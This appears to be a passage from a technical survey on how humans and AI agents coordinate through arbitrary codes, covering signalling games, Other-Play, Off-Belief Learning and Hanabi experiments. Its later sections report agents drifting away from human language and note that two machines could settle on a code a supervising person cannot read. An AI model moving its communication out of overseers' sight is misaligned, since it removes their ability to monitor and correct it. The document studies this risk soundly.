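Lazarski and Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They argue that, however accurate its model of people is, it responds more to what a person does and so gives her more control over the outcome. Their block-building game shows what this control costs. Suppose that people want shape A 10 per cent of the time and shape B otherwise, and that the robot knows this. With perfectly rational players, the four pairs build the right shape this often:

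| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 100% | 90% |
| Literal human | 55% | 90% |

The literal robot always builds B. A literal human who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly builds A. The pragmatic robot is better on average only if more than 78 per cent of people use the signal. When people want A more than a third of the time, the two robots respond identically.

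If someone uses the robot only once, these figures favour the literal design. If she uses it every day, Lazarski and Fisac's argument is much stronger. After the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape a few times, she can learn to start on top when she wants B, whereas nothing she could learn would make the literal robot build A.

This defence depends on people learning how the robot interprets them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people can learn this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and it requires a model of how people choose. Suppose people compare two clips of a car that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Under one model, people prefer the clip in which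 the car has earned more so far. Under another, they prefer the clip in which it made better decisions, even if the reward comes later.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. Showing people the quantity a preference model uses brought their choices close to that model's predictions, but this requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to follow a model also worked, and is possible in practice. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

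So people can learn to give feedback in the form that a system expects, but it is less clear whether the training lasts. When trained participants had to apply what they had learned to a new task, their choices no longer conformed at all to one of the models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had tired the participants out.

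## Why can an equilibrium rest on an arbitrary code?

Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to tell a robot which of two objects to pick up, one blue and one red. Fisac and colleagues point out that two codes work equally well. Each button can mean the object of its own colour, or each can mean the other object. If the person expects the robot to pick up the red object when she presses blue, she will press blue when she wants the red object, and the robot is then right to pick it up. Neither gains by changing alone, so the reversed code is an equilibrium too. Most people would expect the colours to match, but the reward does not depend on whether they do.

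### Counting the codes

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 as solutions to recurring coordination problems, as *Lexical Consensus* (2026) recounts. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender learns which of n meanings is true and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks a meaning, and both earn a reward if that meaning is the true one.

The sender can give the first meaning any of the n signals, the next any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes. That is 2 for the buttons, 120 for five signals and about 3.6 million for ten. If the sender and receiver each pick a code at random, the receiver's code is equally likely to attach any given signal to each of the n meanings, so he is right 1/n of the time on average, no better than if he ignored the signals. With two meanings, the pair either always succeed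 or always fail. With five, they pick the same code once in 120 times, and in 37 per cent of cases the receiver misunderstands every signal.

If both parties rename the signals in the same way, their reward stays the same. Training a program only on the joint reward therefore does not favour the code a person would use, and the program settles on a code by chance. If people use one particular code for five signals, and all codes are equally likely to emerge from training, about one run in 120 will produce it.

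### What literal meaning rules out

Literal meanings can greatly reduce the number of possible codes, because zeros in M rule codes out. For the eight toys with optional functions, the triangular M permits only one of the 40,320 one-to-one codes. Without zeros, M only favours some codes over others. A blue button that fits blue objects slightly better will steer a recursion that starts from M, but training that starts from random behaviour can still end on the reversed code.

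Even an action with a useful effect of its own can acquire the wrong meaning. The room example with the window and the dial has a stable fixed point at β = 5 where the person makes the wrong choice at the window about 99 per cent of the time, and the robot, expecting this, sets the dial correctly. Repeated reasoning leads to this point if the robot initially expects the right choice less than about 42 per cent of the time. The pair earn 0.99 instead of 1.095, so a designer could detect the problem by comparing payoffs, but this would not work in the example with the buttons, where the payoffs are identical.

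### Focal points

People often solve such problems without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends should go if they lose each other in New York and cannot communicate. Any place will do if both choose it, so each needs an option that stands out to both. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect people to choose between the two button codes in the same way.

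In a 1994 experiment, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked people open questions, such as to name a flower or a number. Some could give any answer they liked, while others were rewarded for giving the same answer as a stranger. Those trying to match agreed much more often, and on some questions their most common answer differed from the most common free choice. They were apparently looking for an answer that would stand out to someone else. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that even tiny differences between the two players' payoffs could disrupt this kind of coordination. That difficulty shouldn't arise in an assistance game, where both players receive the same payoff.

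Focal points depend on labels and experience that both parties have. A learning program that sees its options only as numbered actions has neither.

### Agents that learn with themselves

Arbitrary codes arise in practice through self-play, in which a program learns by playing with a copy of itself. Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. A hint identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Hints are scarce, so players gain by giving them extra meanings.

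Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 self-play agents separately. The agents averaged 23.97 when each played with a copy of itself, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where partners come from different training runs. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

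Agents can also agree with one another and still confuse people. A self-play agent from earlier work averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. It averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with it.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, trains an agent with a partner whose version of the game has different labels. If J is the expected reward and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, the agents maximise

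average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies. A code that depends on arbitrary labels then fails in most training games.

In a game with ten levers, two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two players who trained separately match only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play chooses the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one both players can identify without labels.

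In Hanabi, the relabelling permutes the colours. Training with it raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 for agents that also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. The club members averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on 2. These results are encouraging, though each person played only one game with each agent.

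Other-Play excludes different codes depending on which relabellings the designer lists. Suppose a relabelling swaps the colours of the buttons and the objects together. The reversed code survives, because "blue means red and red means blue" is the same rule after the swap. With three colours, only the matching code survives every such relabelling. If the buttons and objects can change colour separately, no code survives and the robot can only guess. In Hanabi, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours leaves that rule unchanged, so Other-Play can't remove it.

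Other-Play can also leave several incompatible strategies tied for best, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for breaking ties. Some games offer nothing to base such a rule on. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) have two agents try to pick the same card out of five, with the positions and colours scrambled differently for each agent. During seven rounds of pointing, each agent can see which card its partner is attending to, and the two learn to converge on a shared choice, as people might by following each other's gaze. In this game and two others, separately trained agents coordinated better with that signal than with the alternatives tested. The method requires that the agent can observe its partner's attention.

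### Rewarding randomness

A simpler method, from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, doesn't need a list of relabellings. It adds a reward for randomness during training. They prove that if this reward is large enough, an idealised form of training always leads to the same strategy. Any relabelling of that strategy would be a solution too, and since there is only one solution, relabelling can't change it. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action, which removes the randomness.

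In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on randomness from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and hardly changed the self-play score. However, a large reward for randomness can make agents too unreliable to cooperate. In one game, a player can give up 8 to show her partner a hidden animal, after which a correct guess earns 10. The trained agents took a sure payoff of 1 instead of the 2 this plan would net, because the partner's guesses during training were too random to make the plan worthwhile. Forkel and colleagues tested agents only with other agents, so the Hanabi score doesn't show that people would understand them.

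### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning controls how an agent interprets its partner. In ordinary training, an agent uses the same strategy to interpret its partner's past moves and to predict future ones, so a private code can sustain itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, separate the two. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed strategy π₀ had produced them, and plans on the assumption that everyone will follow the new strategy π₁ from now on:

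π₁(a | history) ∝ exp(Q(a | history) / T).

Q is the expected reward of action a under those assumptions, and T sets how random the choice is. At the first level, π₀ is random play. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond what the rules guarantee. If she says a card is green, it is green, but the hint is no evidence that the card is playable. Hu and colleagues call a strategy "grounded" if it uses only the information that the rules guarantee.

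They prove that each π₀ and positive T lead to exactly one π₁. At the last move, the agent's beliefs depend only on π₀, so Q has one possible value for each action, and the formula gives one strategy. The same argument applies to each earlier move in turn. The equations of Fisac and colleagues allowed several solutions because the robot's beliefs depended on the strategy to be solved for. The proof requires players to take turns. If two players move at once and win by matching, there is again more than one solution.

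Further levels reintroduce conventions gradually. A level-2 player interprets moves as if a level-1 player had made them, a level-3 player interprets them as if a level-2 player had, and so on. This is like the recursion that starts from a literal learner, except that the agent always expects its partner to cooperate well in future.

In a small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off at no cost, pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, or quit and earn 1. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code, but when separately trained agents are paired, half of the pairs have opposite codes and lose 10. An ordinary level-1 player in Alice's role quits because it expects Bob to guess at random whatever he learns. The level-1 agent in Off-Belief Learning pays to show the animal and earns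 5 with any partner trained the same way.

In Hanabi, level 1 scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so players can do well with almost no conventions. Level 4 scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. When paired with a program that imitated human players, level 1 scored 13.56 and level 4 scored 16.76, while Other-Play scored 8.55.

In a 2025 study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues), 241 people each played Hanabi with two AI partners. The Off-Belief Learning agents got some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The Other-Play agent got low ratings, though it had the highest average score with a varied pool of other AI players. People's scores with a partner only weakly predicted how they rated it. People disliked moves that looked irrational. In 43 per cent of the plays they flagged as questionable, the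 partner had played a card it should have known was unplayable.

The uniqueness result doesn't guarantee a code that people would choose, and in the two-button example it gives no code at all. If the person starts by pressing at random, the presses reveal nothing, so the level-1 robot ignores them. The person then has no reason to prefer either button and keeps pressing at random. Level 2 and every later level therefore stay at chance, even though real people would immediately match the colours.

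### Staying close to human play

To learn conventions that people have adopted for historical reasons, an agent needs human data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, first trained a program to imitate players in about 240,000 online Hanabi games. Their method then chooses actions by

P(a) ∝ human(a) × exp(Q(a) / w),

where human(a) is how likely the imitator is to take the action and w is the weight on acting like a person. Taking logarithms shows that the agent prefers action a to action b only if

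Q(a) − Q(b) > w × log [human(b) / human(a)].

If two actions have the same expected reward, the agent chooses the one people are more likely to take, however small w is. Self-play breaks such ties by accident. A larger reward can still outweigh the human preference. In the stage where the agent learned to respond to modelled humans, w was 0.1, so an action a thousand times less common among people had to add at least 0.69 points of expected reward to be preferred.

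Hu and colleagues tested this with 56 people of mixed ability. The participants averaged 17.18 points with the regularised agent, 16.73 with an agent trained only to respond to the imitator, and 14.54 with human experts who didn't know them. The two agents' scores were too close to show which agent was better. In a further test with experts, the regularised agent averaged 22.23 over 113 games and the other agent 21.21 over 111, which suggests a small advantage but isn't conclusive.

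With less data, this approach can do worse than using none. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from about 148,000 games and released only 3,079 games for others to train on. Average scores with the stand-ins were:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
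| Best response to an imitator | small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play regularised towards an imitator | small set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation alone | small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |

When the imitator learned from all the two-player games, the best response to it scored 22.59, slightly above Off-Belief Learning. The stand-ins come from a community with its own written conventions, so even these scores don't show how well an agent would do with people outside that community.

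### Conventions among language models

Researchers use the naming game to study how language models form conventions. In the classical version, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, a speaker says a word from its list to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer already has the word, both discard all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its own list. Simple programs that follow these rules end up with one shared word without anyone directing them.

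Language models can also settle on an arbitrary code. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) gives an example with 24 copies of GPT-4o and reports that populations can agree on a label that no member favoured beforehand. It calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the random spread of genes. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical programs, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. Models tended to favour particular labels regardless of their position in the list. Such a shared preference could work like a focal point, though copies of a model may share preferences that people don't.

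Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that an influential experiment of this kind can't rule out that the models were reproducing what they had read about the game. They also object that the rule of discarding all other words after a match pushes the population towards agreement. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that small committed groups of models could overturn a convention, as in human experiments. Either way, the labels in these games had no prior meaning, so the results show that models can form arbitrary codes but not that they would abandon human ones.

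### Does starting from human language help?

Models trained on human text already know what words usually mean, which should make an arbitrary code much less likely. The Rational Speech Act recursion supports this argument because, when α is above 1, it strengthens an initial bias towards the human code, as long as no other code has higher utility.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, which tested 17 language models in Hanabi. When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each achieved with copies of itself. By contrast, two self-play agents that each score 24 with copies of themselves can score close to zero with each other. The language models apparently avoid this failure because of their shared background, though the best averaged only about 15 to 18 points.

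That background doesn't guarantee a good match with people. Paired with the human stand-ins from Dizdarević and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 in the two-player game. When it was also given a description of the human conventions, it averaged 9.91, still below self-play. With three players, the corresponding scores were 14.38 and 14.62, better than any other method in the table. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

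Further training can also make agents lose the conventions they learned from people. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained chatbots on human negotiations, then trained them further by having them bargain with each other. When both chatbots kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers held one of them fixed. Dizdarević and colleagues report a similar problem in Hanabi. Self-play that started from a model imitating human players, with no penalty for departing from human play, produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

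Even with such a penalty, the two-player stand-ins played slightly less like humans as they improved. Their self-play scores rose by 3 and 4 points, while their accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63 per cent. They lost little accuracy for a large gain in skill, so the penalty seems to work.

The formula with w shows when drift is likely. Without a penalty, w is zero, so any gain in reward justifies leaving the human code. The gain might come from a shorter message that saves effort or an unusual hint that carries more information. If both partners change together, their reward may not fall, so they may have no incentive to change back. Starting from human language therefore protects against an accidental choice between equally good codes, but much less against a code that earns more reward. The evidence for drift comes from one card game and an older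 chatbot experiment, so it doesn't show how fast current language models would drift.

### Codes that a person could learn

An unfamiliar code isn't necessarily harmful. In Hu and colleagues' 2022 study, Hanabi experts scored 23.14 with other experts but 9.12 with beginners. Beginners scored higher with either AI agent than with the experts. Yet the experts' conventions are entirely human, and beginners could learn them.

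Whether learning is worthwhile depends largely on how long the partners will play together. In the game with the cat and the dog, using the light has a higher average payoff than showing the animal only if the partner has the same code more than 75 per cent of the time, and a stranger has it only half the time. But if one partner switches codes after a failure and the other doesn't, only the first game is at risk, and the light has the higher average payoff when they play more than two games.

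A simple code is easy to learn. If each of n signals has one meaning, a person needs explanations of at most n − 1 of them, so one example is enough for the two buttons. Hu and colleagues found their Other-Play agent's colour hints unusual but easy to understand. A code in which each hint changes its meaning with the state of the game takes far longer to learn. The person may also have to start again if the developer retrains the system and it settles on a different code.

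Agents can't always learn a convention by trial and error, because some mistakes do too much harm. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives the example of two robots that can avoid a collision by both swerving right, both swerving left, or slowing down. Swerving works only if they already share a convention about which way to swerve, so robots that have never met should slow down.

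An arbitrary code can also exclude outsiders. If two machines develop a code together, a person supervising them may be unable to read their messages, even when the machines cooperate perfectly. A reward based only on their joint success would not penalise them for using an unreadable code.
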